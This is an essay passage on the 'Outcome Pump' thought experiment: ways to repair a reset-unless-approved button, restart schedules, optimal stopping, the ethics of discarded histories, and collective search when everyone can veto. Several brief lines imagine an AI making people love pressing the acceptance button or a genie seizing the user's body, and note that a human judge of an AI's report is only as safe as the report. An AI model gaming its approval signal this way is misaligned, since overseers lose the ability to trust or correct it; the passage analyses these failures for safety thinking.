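One way to fix the Regret Button is to reverse its default. A forum user called quinesie proposed an Outcome Pump 2.0, which resets the universe unless somebody presses an "Accept Outcome" button within a set time. Doing nothing no longer accepts the outcome, so the universe resets if a falling beam kills the user. quinesie expected the worst failure to be a stream of silly proposals that lasted until the user gave better instructions or turned the machine off.

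Others soon found worse failures. The building might collapse on you and a brick might land on the "Accept Outcome" button, or a cosmic ray might flip the bit that records acceptance in a computer. An AI might make everyone happy but unintelligent, with a love of pressing the button. These false acceptances matter whenever they are at least about as common as good outcomes.

Requiring a password makes it very unlikely that a falling brick will prevent a reset. In the comments on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, one reader suggests a button that is on by default and that only a lengthy password can switch off, and another suggests a keypad. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters, so a brick would almost never type the right one. The user could still type it because of a very unusual stroke, or because someone is holding a gun to their head. A third reader suggests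 that the future user write a note saying that the outcome is good enough and how much it is worth. Someone replied that the genie would take over the user's body.

Reversing the default also changes which kinds of wireheading survive. People who lie in bliss and ignore the button keep their world under the old rule but lose it under the new one, which requires them to press. In the earlier example, wireheaded worlds were a hundred times as common as good ones. If people pressed the button in only one wireheaded world in a hundred, but in every good world, the two would be equally likely outcomes. The new rule doesn't help against wireheading in which the pleasure comes from pressing the button.

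The designer must also decide how long an acceptance lasts. If a single press is permanent, people can't change their decision in light of what happens later. Yearly renewal lets them do so, but a good world could then be reset because its people forgot to press. If they have a 1% chance of forgetting each year, their world has only about a 37% chance of lasting a century, while a world whose people have a compulsion to press would never be reset for this reason.

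quinesie also had an AI in mind that would simulate the future, report what it found and wait for approval before doing anything. This resembles a safeguard that Yudkowsky described in 2004 and called the Last Judge, in a document that he has since marked as obsolete. The AI would first only work out what it ought to do, and a person would then read its report and decide whether to let it go ahead. This is safer than the button in one respect, since the judge doesn't have to live in the outcome and the outcome can't kill or drug them before they decide. They are judging a report, though, so the method is only as good as the report and their understanding of it.

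Another repair keeps the Regret Button and adds a rule that the world also resets if the person who should press it is dead, unconscious or locked away. This helps only if the detector for these conditions is extremely reliable. In the earlier example, one run in a hundred left nobody able to press the button, and one in a million was good. A detector that missed one in a thousand of the incapacitated runs would still leave ten of them for every good run. If it missed one in 10,000, the two would be equally likely.

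Incapacity is also hard to define. Everyone sleeps and eventually dies, so the rule needs exceptions for sleep and a list of successors. It then needs a way to tell a changed mind from a damaged one. If a woman used to hate her world and now loves it, the detector has to tell whether she learned something or suffered a brain injury. Like the wish for immortality, the rule starts to need a clause for every way a person's judgment can be impaired.

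The cleverest repair leaves loopholes in the condition but limits how improbable a loophole the process can reach. The process resets unless a satisfaction button is pressed. You press it if your mother is safe, and a device also presses it if a die shows a set number of sixes in a row. For ten sixes, the chance is 1 in 6¹⁰, or about one in 60 million. Suppose the chance of a rescue is one in 1,000 trillion, and the chance of a freak stroke that makes you press the button is one in a trillion. Without the die, the process ends with the stroke about 99.9% of the time. With the die, it almost always ends with ten sixes, and it ends with the stroke only about once in 16,500 times. When it ends with ten sixes, the fire takes its ordinary course and your mother is almost certainly not rescued, but the process has done no extra harm.

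This works because the die keeps A, the chance that a run is kept, from falling below about one in 60 million. Resets can make an outcome at most 1/A times as likely as it is in a single run, so no outcome can become more than about 60 million times as likely. The die lets the designer set this limit, which would otherwise depend on how hard people are to please.

Readers of the essay recalled that Isaac Asimov wrote about a similar idea, a chemical called thiotimoline. In one reader's description, the process requires the chemical to get wet. You pour water on it if you like how things turned out, at some risk that a hurricane soaks it instead. To do real damage, you would have to lock the chemical in a safe so strong that only something drastic could reach it. The die, by contrast, leaves an easy and harmless way for the process to stop.

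The number of sixes still has to suit the problem. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a good world, ten sixes will end the process before it finds one only about 1.6% of the time. If the chance is one in a billion, the ten sixes will come first about 94% of the time. The device must also roll its sequence only once per run, because a die that kept rolling for decades would eventually show ten sixes in a row in almost any history.

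The die does not prevent bad outcomes that are fairly common. A wireheaded world with a chance of one in 10,000 is about 6,000 times as likely as ten sixes, so the process will reach it long before the die ends the process. When the die does end the process, it leaves the world in an ordinary run. That is a reasonable way to give up on a burning building. If the post is right about where ordinary histories lead, giving up on the whole world this way would usually mean that everyone dies.

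## What is learned between runs, and what a run costs

If nobody remembers the failed runs, the process can only keep drawing histories or stop. A resetter who remembers them can also improve from one run to the next, and how much this helps depends on what the resetter can learn from each failure.

Suppose one person resets the world and has 1,048,576 (2²⁰) candidate plans, exactly one of which works. If they forget everything and choose at random each time, they need about 1,050,000 runs on average. If they remember which plans failed and never repeat one, they need about 524,000. If every failure also lets them rule out half the remaining plans, twenty failures leave only the plan that works.

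Remembering that a plan failed therefore only halves the search, while learning enough about why it failed makes the search about 50,000 times shorter. Picking one plan out of 2²⁰ takes twenty bits of information. A resetter gains one bit by ruling out half the plans, but only about 1.4 millionths of a bit by learning just that the first plan failed, because they already expected it to fail.

Useful feedback can be simple. Suppose a plan consists of twenty yes-or-no choices, and at the end of each run the resetter can tell how many were right, but not which ones. They can find the right plan in at most 21 runs by changing one choice at a time and seeing whether that number rises or falls.

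Luck makes this slower. If chance events typically move the score up or down by five points, a single run is weak evidence about a choice worth one point. The resetter might have to run each version about 400 times to have a 95% chance of getting all twenty choices right. That comes to about 8,400 runs, still far fewer than a million. But the resetter needs some kind of score, which anonymous resets hardly provide.

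Keeping whatever already works also helps. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones, so he loses only a few parts' work when he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, because Simon counts only five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts at a unit, and most attempts take the full ten.

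A reset destroys everything that people have built, as the phone does to Tempus's watch, but the resetter keeps their memories. They can still work somewhat like Hora if they can check parts of the plan separately. If the twenty choices split into two groups of ten, finding the right choices for one group at a time by blind guessing takes 2,048 runs on average. With four groups of five, it takes 128. The resetter must be able to recognise that one group is right in a world that failed for other reasons. They can't do this if, for example, a treaty helps only alongside a technology that nobody has invented yet.

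### Will the answer fit in one head?

The 2022 comment raised the worry that a solution might be too complicated for one person to remember when they return to the start. They would have to remember the plan itself and whatever they need to know to carry it out. They wouldn't have to remember every failure, because if they try the plans in a fixed order, the number of the last one is enough.

Yudkowsky's example figure of 13,333 bits for human values is equivalent to about 4,000 decimal digits, which a dedicated memoriser could learn. His upper limit of a billion bits is about 300 million digits, more than anyone could memorise. The resetter can leave out anything that other people would work out again during the next run, but must remember the lessons that come only from a failed run.

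How much the player has to store also depends on the opponent. In the comment's chess match against God, the player may need far less than a table of every position.

A game of twenty moves, in which two players alternate and always have two options, can go about a million ways. A player who moves first and plans a reply to everything the opponent might do needs only 1,023 entries, because their own choices rule out most positions. If the opponent always answers the same moves in the same way, the player needs to remember only ten moves, and can find a sequence that works, if there is one, in at most 1,024 games.

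The usual estimates put the number of legal chess positions above 10⁴⁰. Even the square root of that, 10²⁰, is far more than a person could memorize, though the moves of one game would fit on a page. So a resetter with an ordinary memory could hold God to a draw if God always answered the same moves the same way, but probably couldn't if God varied his play.

A restarted world seems more like the opponent who varies. The conjecture assumes that history probably runs differently each time, and a resetter who acts on what they remember changes it further. After a few years, a memorised script would no longer match events. The resetter would need a general understanding of what goes wrong, which takes less memory than a table but isn't guaranteed to work.

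### When to abandon a run

The resetter must also decide how long to give each run. Computer scientists have the same problem with Las Vegas algorithms, which always give a correct answer but take a random amount of time. An unlucky start can lead to a very long search, and restarting the program with new random choices may be quicker than waiting.

For example, suppose one history in ten turns out well after twenty years, and the others only after 10,000. Someone who never resets waits about 9,000 years on average, while someone who resets after every twenty unsuccessful years waits an average of 200, because each attempt takes twenty years and one in ten succeeds.

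A real resetter wouldn't know that twenty years was the right limit. In 1993 Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman published a schedule that doesn't require this knowledge. In years, its runs would last 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each time two runs of the same length have been completed, the next run is twice as long, so most runs are short, with an occasional long one.

*Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) restates the guarantee by Luby and his colleagues. If somebody who knew all the odds could finish in an average time of ℓ, the universal schedule takes at most a constant multiple of ℓ log ℓ. In the example it takes about 1,500 years, which is between seven and eight times the ideal 200 but about a sixth of the wait without resets. They also proved that the bound is tight in the worst case, as *Faster Motion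 Planning via Restarts* (2025) notes. That paper applies restarts to programs that find a robot's path by random sampling, to shorten the average search and make extremely long ones rarer.

A resetter who remembers when earlier runs turned out well can improve on a universal schedule. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) studies the related task of choosing one schedule for a whole set of problems. Even with well-timed restarts, the total time varies widely. *Optimal stochastic restart renders fluctuations in first passage times universal* (2015) considers restarts that come at random moments, at a constant rate. If the best rate is above zero, the standard deviation of the total time at that rate equals its mean. A search that takes 200 years on average might easily take 400.

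Restarts shorten a search only if a long run is likely to need even longer. If a history has the same chance of turning out well every year, restarting makes no difference. If a good world takes 300 years to build, every shorter run is wasted. The schedule also needs a counter that survives each reset. It cuts off histories that nobody has complained about, and the people in them might mind, which isn't a concern when restarting a program.

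### When to accept a run

The discussion so far has assumed that a run either works or fails. If runs differ in quality, the resetter has to decide what is good enough, which is a standard problem in economics. McMillan and Rothschild (1994), in *Search*, describe a searcher who pays a fixed cost for each random draw, such as a job offer, and either keeps it or pays to draw again. The best strategy is to set a threshold and accept the first draw that reaches it.

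Write c for the cost of a run, X for the value of a new run and z for the threshold. If the searcher doesn't mind waiting, the threshold satisfies

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which a new run exceeds z, counting the excess as zero for runs below z. If a resetter's present run is worth exactly z, the average gain from one more try equals its cost, c, so they are indifferent between stopping and trying again. Another try is worth the cost only if the present run is worth less than z.

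If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average excess is (1 − z)²/2. Setting this equal to a cost per run of c = 0.02 gives z = 0.8. One run in five reaches this threshold, so the resetter needs five runs on average, at a total cost of 0.1. The accepted run is worth 0.9 on average, which leaves a net value of 0.8, equal to the threshold.

A rational resetter therefore settles for less than the best. They would keep a world worth 0.81 even though they know better ones are possible, because the expected improvement would not justify more runs. Real people may settle for even less. *Sequential Search with Recall* reports that people in earlier studies used thresholds, but typically set them lower than would maximise expected value.

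Lowering c makes the resetter more demanding, but cutting it to a hundredth of its value only multiplies the expected number of runs by ten. A wider spread of outcomes also makes the resetter more demanding, even if the average stays the same. If values ranged from −0.5 to 1.5 instead, the threshold would rise from 0.8 to about 1.22. Some of these worlds would be terrible, but the resetter could discard those and keep a good one. This makes risk attractive to the resetter, while the people in the terrible worlds bear the harm.

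Resetting destroys the rejected world, but this doesn't affect the strategy as long as the odds and costs stay the same, because, as McMillan and Rothschild point out, the searcher would never go back to something they had rejected. If the cost of searching rises, the threshold falls, and the searcher may want an option they turned down. For example, a resetter who grows tired after a hundred lives may regret discarding the third. Someone who is still learning what worlds are possible can make a similar mistake, for instance by discarding a rare good world early because they assume such worlds are common.

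A resetter with memory can also choose which plan to try next. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, gives each option a threshold. The searcher tries the option with the highest threshold first, and stops when the best result so far is at least as good as every remaining threshold. Suppose a cautious plan always produces a world worth 0.6, and a bold plan produces a world worth 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. With c = 0.02, the cautious plan's threshold is 0.58 and the bold plan's is 0.8. The bold plan should come first even though it is worth only 0.1 on average, because the cautious plan is still available if it fails. This assumes that the reset button still works after the bold plan fails, which may not be true if the plan involves a powerful AI.

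### When there is always something better

As the cost of a run approaches zero, the threshold in the first example approaches 1, the top of the range. At zero cost the resetter has no reason to keep any run below the top, and the chance of drawing one exactly at the top is zero, so the search never ends.

There may also be no best outcome. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983 about EverBetter Wine, which improves with age forever. Whenever you open the bottle, you would have done better to wait, but if you always wait, you never drink it. A resetter who can always get a better world without giving anything up is in the same position.

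Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, tell a crueller version in which Donald Trump arrives in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. God repeats the offer at the end of each day in Hell, and he always accepts because each deal looks good by itself. He therefore spends eternity in Hell, owed more and more days in Heaven. According to Arntzenius and colleagues, he errs by judging each deal without considering which later deals he will accept. A resetter who keeps giving up decent worlds for the chance of better ones could make the same mistake.

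They also argue that where no option is best, there is no single answer to what one should do. If the benefits are unlimited, we can only say that some choices are better than others. For example, it would be better for the resetter to commit to stopping after two million runs than after one million, but either is far better than never stopping.

Such a commitment has to be very reliable. In Satan's apple, another of their puzzles, Eve can eat any finite number of pieces of an apple, but she is expelled from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. She is always better off taking one more piece, so if she can't bind herself and believes that her present choice doesn't affect later ones, it is rational for her to take them all. A footnote credits Jamie Dreier with noting that even a tiny independent chance of taking each later piece would get her expelled. Similarly, a resetter who has sworn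 to stop but has a one-in-ten-million chance of relapsing each day will eventually reset again.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is ruined because she can't bind herself, and that her ruin doesn't count against her rationality or standard decision theory. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates about decisions, and rejects it. Either way, the practical advice is to fix the stopping point in advance, for example with a button that breaks after a set number of uses.

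Pollock later gave up the idea that a rational agent searches for the best plan. *Plans And Decisions* (Pollock, 2005) describes decision-making as a process with no precise target that never finishes. A resetter who took this view might keep a good world and go on improving it without resetting.

A positive cost per run usually ends the search even when there is no best world. Suppose that values have no upper limit but become exponentially rarer as they rise, with an average of 1. At c = 0.02, the threshold for stopping is about 3.9, and the resetter reaches it after fifty runs on average. The exceptions are extreme cases, such as when the average value is infinite and the expected gain from another run is therefore infinite at every threshold. Because the cost usually ends the search, it matters a great deal what that cost includes.

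### Whether discarded lives count

For a selfish resetter, c might be the boredom of growing up again. But a run also contains billions of other people, and whether c should include their lives depends partly on what a reset does.

Under postselection there are no failed runs, so nobody suffers in them. The same claim is much less convincing for serial runs, even though the reset removes every trace of the failed history, including its suffering, from the world that continues. Someone who dies in pain, alone and unrecorded, has still been in pain. If the resetter remembers the failed run, there is also a witness to that suffering.

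The people in a discarded run also can't tell that somebody will discard it. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* argues that what matters in comparing two brains of yours is whether you can tell them apart "from the inside", without a mirror or an outside examiner. By that test, a toothache in a run that ends at midnight is no different from the same toothache in a run that continues, so it would be odd to care about only one of them.

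A harder question is whether an experience counts again when it is repeated exactly. Runs share a starting point, so many people may have the same experiences for a while after each reset. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences (Duplication) or one (Unification), and defends Duplication.

He argues on ethical grounds that if Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, and torturing someone might be harmless if an exact copy of their brain state existed elsewhere. If the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, every possible human brain state probably occurs somewhere, so nothing anyone did could create new pain or pleasure, which he finds unbelievable. He adds that it would be strange if your brain stopped producing experiences at 10:34 tonight because it had entered a sequence of states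 that had already occurred elsewhere. This last example applies directly to repeated runs, because there too the earlier copy is in the past.

Arnold Zuboff is the only author Bostrom found who explicitly took the other side. Zuboff imagines surgeons exchanging the matter of two identical brains, piece by piece, between opposite ends of an operating table. You never seem to move, yet you end up at the other end, so Zuboff infers that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom answers that there are two matching streams of experience throughout, whichever brain you say has moved.

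On a mailing list, Bruno (2008) called Bostrom's ethical argument "wishful thinking", since an unwelcome conclusion might still be true. He thought ethics could survive even if every experience occurs, because some histories are more common than others. His criticism is reasonable, but Bostrom also has an argument about evidence. In an infinite universe, some observers will misread any measurement. Readings are still good evidence because correct ones are far more common, but Unification counts each possible experience once, which would remove this difference. Bruno's own solution also relies on how common different histories are, so it is hard to dismiss repeated suffering as adding nothing.

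The dispute makes only a limited difference for resets, because Unification discounts only exact repetitions, and histories that run differently soon stop repeating. If people's experiences match those of an earlier run for only the first year of a twenty-year run, Unification removes at most a twentieth of that run's suffering from the total.

A reset may also harm people by ending their lives. After a fifty-year run, most people alive would have been born since the starting point, and they probably wouldn't be born in the next run, because chance events would lead to different children. But a failed run can contain many good lives, which offset some of its harm for anyone who adds up good and bad. Past suffering is no reason to keep a run that has gone wrong, so the resetter should compare what lies ahead in that run with what people are likely to go through in the runs that would replace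 it.

Suppose values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each run causes the resetter 0.00005 in boredom. Each run also does an average of 0.5 in harm to other people before the resetter decides whether to keep it. The weight in the table could be the probability that these people's suffering counts.

| Weight given to people in failed runs | Cost per run (c) | Threshold (z) | Expected runs |
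|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.00505 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 4% | 0.02005 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 25% | 0.12505 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 100% | 0.50005 | about 0 | 1 |

A 1% chance that the suffering counts reduces the expected number of runs from 100 to 10. If the suffering counts fully, the resetter should keep practically anything the first run produces, and it would have been slightly better not to start.

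These results assume that the harm in one run is half the difference between the worst and best worlds. If the accepted world lasts a million years and a failed run lasts fifty, the harm might be closer to 0.00005 of that difference. Even if the resetter gives that harm full weight, the threshold falls only to about 0.986, and the resetter still expects about 71 runs. Someone who expects a very long future therefore has a strong reason to keep resetting, even though this harms everyone in the failed runs.

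The same comparison applies to the earlier example, in which good worlds were a hundred times rarer than wireheaded ones. Resetting the wireheaded worlds as well made a good world certain, but took about 990,000 more runs on average. The extra runs are worthwhile only if the harm from each is less than about a millionth of the difference in value between the two worlds. Suppose each run lasts fifty years, and each year of a run does as much harm as a year in the good world does good, compared with a year in a wireheaded one. The good world would then have to last at least 50 million years to justify the extra runs.

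## When everyone holds a reset button

A person with the only reset button can weigh the burden of another run against what it might bring. If everyone has a button, each person makes that comparison. A run then continues only while everyone prefers it to another run, so any one person can veto any history. The 2022 commenter worried that such a world might loop forever, possibly because of Arrow's theorem.

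### Does Arrow's theorem make the loop endless?

The economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine people's rankings of some options into one group ranking. He wanted a rule that could handle any combination of rankings. If everyone prefers A to B, the group should rank A above B. The group's order of A and B should depend only on how people rank those two. No single person should get their way on every pair regardless of what the others want. If the group ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it should rank A at least as high as C. Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions when a finite group chooses among three or more options.

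Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a universal veto because the veto doesn't rank every pair of options. If Ana prefers A and Ben prefers B, each blocks the other's choice and the pair stays unranked. The economist Amartya Sen described a version, the Pareto-extension rule, that treats such pairs as ties. It ranks one option above another only if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Suppose Ana ranks fish above stew above omelette for supper, while Ben ranks omelette above fish above stew. Both prefer fish to stew, so fish ranks above stew. They disagree about how omelette compares with each of the other dishes, so omelette ties with both. This breaks Arrow's consistency condition, which requires two options that tie with a third to tie with each other, but the rule meets all his other conditions.

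Suppose we keep Arrow's other conditions but require consistency only where one option strictly beats another, so that ties needn't carry over. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that some group of people, now known as an oligarchy, can then impose anything all its members prefer, and that each member can stop the overall ranking from going against them on any pair of options. If the oligarchy has only one member, that person is a dictator. Under Sen's rule the oligarchy includes everyone, which makes power as equal as possible but leads to deadlock, because a larger group agrees on fewer pairs.

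Deadlock in an ordinary committee usually leaves things as they are, but in a resetting world it sends everyone back to the start. Suppose there are only two possible histories, one where Ana rules the world and one where Ben does, and each would rather restart forever than live under the other. Whoever isn't ruling will press the button every time. The commenter was right that a universal veto can loop forever, but Arrow's theorem isn't the reason, because it doesn't apply when there are only two possible histories. The loop is endless when no reachable outcome is better for everyone than another run. Whether such an outcome exists depends on what people expect from another run, which depends on what everybody else will accept.

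### Search by committee

Economists call this problem collective search. *Search by Committee* (Albrecht, Anderson and Vroman, 2007) models a group that looks at one option at a time, as when a couple views flats or a university department interviews candidates. Each member's value for the option is drawn independently from the same distribution between 0 and 1. The search ends when enough members vote to stop. Members can't return to a rejected option or pay each other for votes. A universal veto means that stopping requires every member's vote.

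Everyone in the model has the same discount factor d, which is the fraction of an outcome's value that remains if it arrives one round later. In a resetting world, d could reflect impatience, or a chance of 1 − d that the world fails to restart. The model also assumes that people consider only the current option when they vote, not the history of the search. This is a simplification for a university department, but people who remember no earlier runs have no history to consider.

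Albrecht and colleagues prove that if the distribution of values is well behaved, there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium, in which every member uses the same threshold. That threshold is always lower than a lone searcher's, because the other members make a fresh draw worth less. Under a universal veto, for instance, they may reject an option that you would have loved. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and d is 0.9, a lone searcher accepts anything above about 0.63 and needs 2.7 draws on average. If two people must both agree, each accepts anything above about 0.515, but they need about 4.2 draws on average.

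The same equations show what happens as the group grows. If each of N people accepts any run worth at least z to them, all of them accept a given run with probability P = (1 − z)ᴺ, and an accepted run is worth (1 + z)/2 to each person on average. Each person therefore expects

V = P(1 + z)/2 + (1 − P)dV

and accepts whatever is at least as good as trying again, so z = dV. With d = 0.99, the results are as follows.

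| People with a button | Lowest value each accepts | Average number of runs | Value each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 8 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 16 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 88 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.064 | 730 | 0.064 |
| 8 billion | 0.000000003 | 17 billion | 0.000000003 |

Eight billion people would each accept almost any outcome, but they would still wait through billions of runs because in nearly every run somebody draws a value close to zero. Without buttons, the first run would give each person 0.5 on average. In this example, any group of six or more would do better without the buttons.

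Patience can reverse this. Albrecht and colleagues prove that for a group of any fixed size, unanimity becomes the best voting rule once the members are patient enough. If fewer votes are needed, you may have to live with an option that is bad for you. Under unanimity, the only danger is that others will reject an option that is good for you, which patient people mind less. But the group may need to be extraordinarily patient. A hundred people in the example would do better with the buttons than with the first run only if they discounted each run by no more than a few parts in 10³¹.

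A wider spread of outcomes helps a lone resetter, but it can hurt two people who each have a veto. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues with d = 0.65, widening the range of values from 1–3 to 0.5–3.5 lowers the pair's threshold from about 1.25 to 1.22. The threshold is proportional to what each member expects to get, so the pair are slightly worse off. The same change would raise a lone resetter's threshold from about 1.32 to 1.38.

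Assuming that people's values are independent makes the table look worse than it should. Nearly everyone dislikes plague and famine, so the same runs tend to be bad for everybody. If people's values matched perfectly, a group of any size would behave like one resetter. A universal veto therefore favours histories in which people are very alike, whether they came to agree through discussion or something made them alike.

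### Splitting one unit

People's interests can also be directly opposed. Suppose each run divides one unit of something between Ana and Ben, with every split equally likely, and the split stands only if neither presses the button. This is the two-person case of a model in *Bargaining over Randomly Generated Offers* (Compte and Jehiel, 2004).

Let a be the smallest share that each of them accepts. Both accept when Ana's share is between a and 1 − a, which has probability 1 − 2a, and by symmetry an accepted split gives each of them a half on average. If V is what each expects before a run, then V = (1 − 2a)/2 + 2a × dV. In equilibrium they accept any share at least as good as trying again, so a = dV. Putting this into the equation and rearranging gives

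2da² − (1 + d)a + d/2 = 0

The smaller solution is the one that makes sense, because two people can't both get more than a half.

| Discount factor d | Smallest share accepted | Average number of runs | Value lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 3.5 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 0.45 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 0.48 | 32 | 3% |
| 0.9999 | 0.495 | 100 | 1% |

As the two people lose less from each reset, both hold out for something closer to a half, and fewer splits satisfy them both. When they lose nothing, d is 1 and the equation becomes 2(a − ½)² = 0, so each insists on a full half. Only an exactly equal split would satisfy them both, and the chance of drawing one is zero, so they reset forever. Neither is being spiteful or unreasonable, because if both were willing to accept 0.45, each could expect a half by waiting, and would have a reason to ask for a little more.

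The commenter hoped that the finite number of possible worlds might prevent this, and sometimes it does. If Ana and Ben are dividing 100 coins, one of the 101 possible splits is equal, and with free resets they reach it after 101 runs on average. With 99 coins, however, somebody always gets 49 or fewer. As long as that person expects the two of them to settle eventually, they can expect 49.5 coins on average by waiting, so they press the button.

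As Ana and Ben become more patient, waiting becomes less of a burden to them, because the number of runs grows more slowly than their patience. The burden on the people in the failed runs grows, if their lives count. Waiting doesn't increase the total, since every split adds up to one unit, but it protects Ana and Ben from ending up with a very small share. Without the buttons, one run in five would leave one of them with less than a tenth of the unit.

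The waiting gets much worse as the number of people grows. With d = 0.9999, two people lose 1% of the value, while four lose nearly 10% and need about 1,100 runs. By the same formula, a hundred people lose 89% and need about 82,000 runs.

Compte and Jehiel also prove an encouraging result for small groups when outcomes can vary in every way that matters to each person. As everyone becomes more patient, the group's outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains compared with never agreeing. This solution is efficient and gives everyone some gain. It also doesn't depend on which outcomes are common, as long as none is impossible. When the chance of a reset was fixed for each outcome, common outcomes kept their advantage over rare ones. Very patient people instead accept only a small region of outcomes, within which the prior makes almost no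 difference.

If people differ in patience, the most patient gain the most. Suppose Ana and Ben are both very patient, but each reset reduces an outcome's value by ten times as large a fraction for Ben as for Ana. Ana then gets about ten elevenths of the unit. If everyone could reset, the terms would therefore favour whoever minds a restart least, perhaps a fanatic or someone with no children to lose.

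### Eight billion buttons

In these models, people press only after comparing the present run with another. Real people would also press by mistake, or in a moment of anger or despair. Suppose each of eight billion people has a one-in-10-billion chance of pressing in any given year. That makes an average of 0.8 presses a year, so the chance of a year without a reset is e⁻⁰·⁸, or about 45%. The average run lasts about 15 months. A run would have an even chance of lasting a century if each person's chance of pressing were about one in 1.2 trillion per year.

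One in 10 billion is far too optimistic. If one person in a million pressed once during an eighty-year life, there would be a hundred presses a year, and the average run would last less than four days.

A world with few people goes much longer between resets. With the same one-in-10-billion chance per person, a world of a thousand people lasts 10 million years, about eight million times as long as a world of eight billion. A nearly empty world could therefore come up eight million times less often than a crowded one and still take up as much time in the long run, even if its inhabitants were no happier.

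One remedy is to require more than one press. If a reset takes two presses within 24 hours, the world of eight billion lasts about 570 years on average instead of 15 months. A quorum of a thousand would practically rule out accidental resets, but it would also let a world continue with 999 people in torment if nobody else objected strongly enough to press.

### Letting a majority decide

A stronger version of the same remedy lets a run continue if a fixed share of people accept it. In *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, Compte and Jehiel (2010) worked out which share is best in a very large group. Each proposal has a common part, which is worth the same to everyone, and a personal part, which differs between members and averages zero. In their example, the common part is spread evenly between −1 and 3, the personal part is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and never agreeing is worth 0.

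In a very large group, somebody's personal part is always close to −1, so even the best proposal, with a common part of 3, is worth only about 2 to that person. Under unanimity, they accept it only if waiting is worth no more than that, so the search has to last long enough for delay to reduce everyone's expected value to about 2. Under simple majority rule, patient members get close to 3. If a quarter of the votes is enough, they get 2.5, because members accept mediocre proposals for fear that another quarter will soon pass a worse one.

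If the common part could never exceed 1, requiring unanimity would make the large group search forever, because even the best proposal would leave the unluckiest member no better off than never agreeing. This makes the commenter's fear about incompatible desires precise by comparing the most that a history can offer everybody with the most that one person can lose from it.

The result seems to contradict Albrecht and colleagues, who found unanimity best for patient groups. But they fix the size of the group and then make its members more patient, while Compte and Jehiel first make the group very large. The large-group result is probably the better guide for eight billion people. The histories of a world also differ in many ways, and Compte and Jehiel (2010) report in *Bargaining and Majority Rules* that when proposals vary along many dimensions, a group accepts a large set of them under every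 rule except unanimity.

Majority rule saves time but leaves whoever is outvoted with less. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl split one unit at random, with every split equally likely. If all three must accept and d is 0.99, they need about 25 runs, and none ends up with less than 0.27. If two votes are enough, they need only three runs on average, even with unlimited patience. The two who accept then get an average of four ninths each, and the third person gets an average of one ninth. Before the draw, each should prefer majority rule, because they expect about a third either way and use fewer runs, though the person who is outvoted may disagree afterward.

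### Paying people not to press

Much of the trouble under unanimity comes from having to accept or reject each run as it is. If Ana could give Ben part of her share after the draw, they could settle in the first run. Suppose they always settle at once and each expects half the unit on average. With d = 0.9, waiting for the next run is then worth 0.45 to each, so they need 0.9 in total to settle. Since they have a whole unit to divide, whoever drew the larger share can top up the other to 0.45 and still keep at least 0.45. The same holds for any number of people, because together they never need more than d of the unit.

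Compte and Jehiel find that such payments reverse their result for large groups. In the model they use for comparison, members can divide a pie however they like, its size changes from round to round, and unanimity is the best rule. A majority can accept a small pie and share it among themselves, while a group that has to satisfy everyone waits for a larger one. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman compared majority rule and unanimity in an experiment on this kind of bargaining. In theory, people under majority rule sometimes settle too early because they fear that a later majority will leave them out, and people under unanimity don't. The results strongly supported this prediction.

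Payments work only if the winners have something that the losers want. Money may do little for someone whose engagement has ended or whose child has died. Somebody would also have to find out what each of eight billion people needs, and everyone would have a reason to exaggerate.

Payments can help even when people disagree about what a good world is. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine how much payments can help in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which is about the long-term future, not resets. They doubt that people will come to share one view of what is good. They argue that people agree about health and wealth today partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, and because people have done little moral reflection so far. With more reflection, their views could move further apart, just as two people who set out from the same spot are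 still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

Trade may make full agreement unnecessary. A rich collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them with a tiny part of the world's wealth, because their owners care about them less. Similarly, most people might be content with a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way, while a minority who want as much happiness as possible use all the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they want. People with different views can also value the same thing, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

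Trade achieves much less when people want as much as possible of the same resources for different purposes. Two people who worship different gods may gain less from a bargain with each other than either would from a bargain with an environmentalist, because nobody can devote the same act of worship to both gods. Ana and Ben's split is a pure case, since each values every bit of the unit and gets nothing from the other's share. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average be worth less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of some of the arguments in the essay, then revised it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis.

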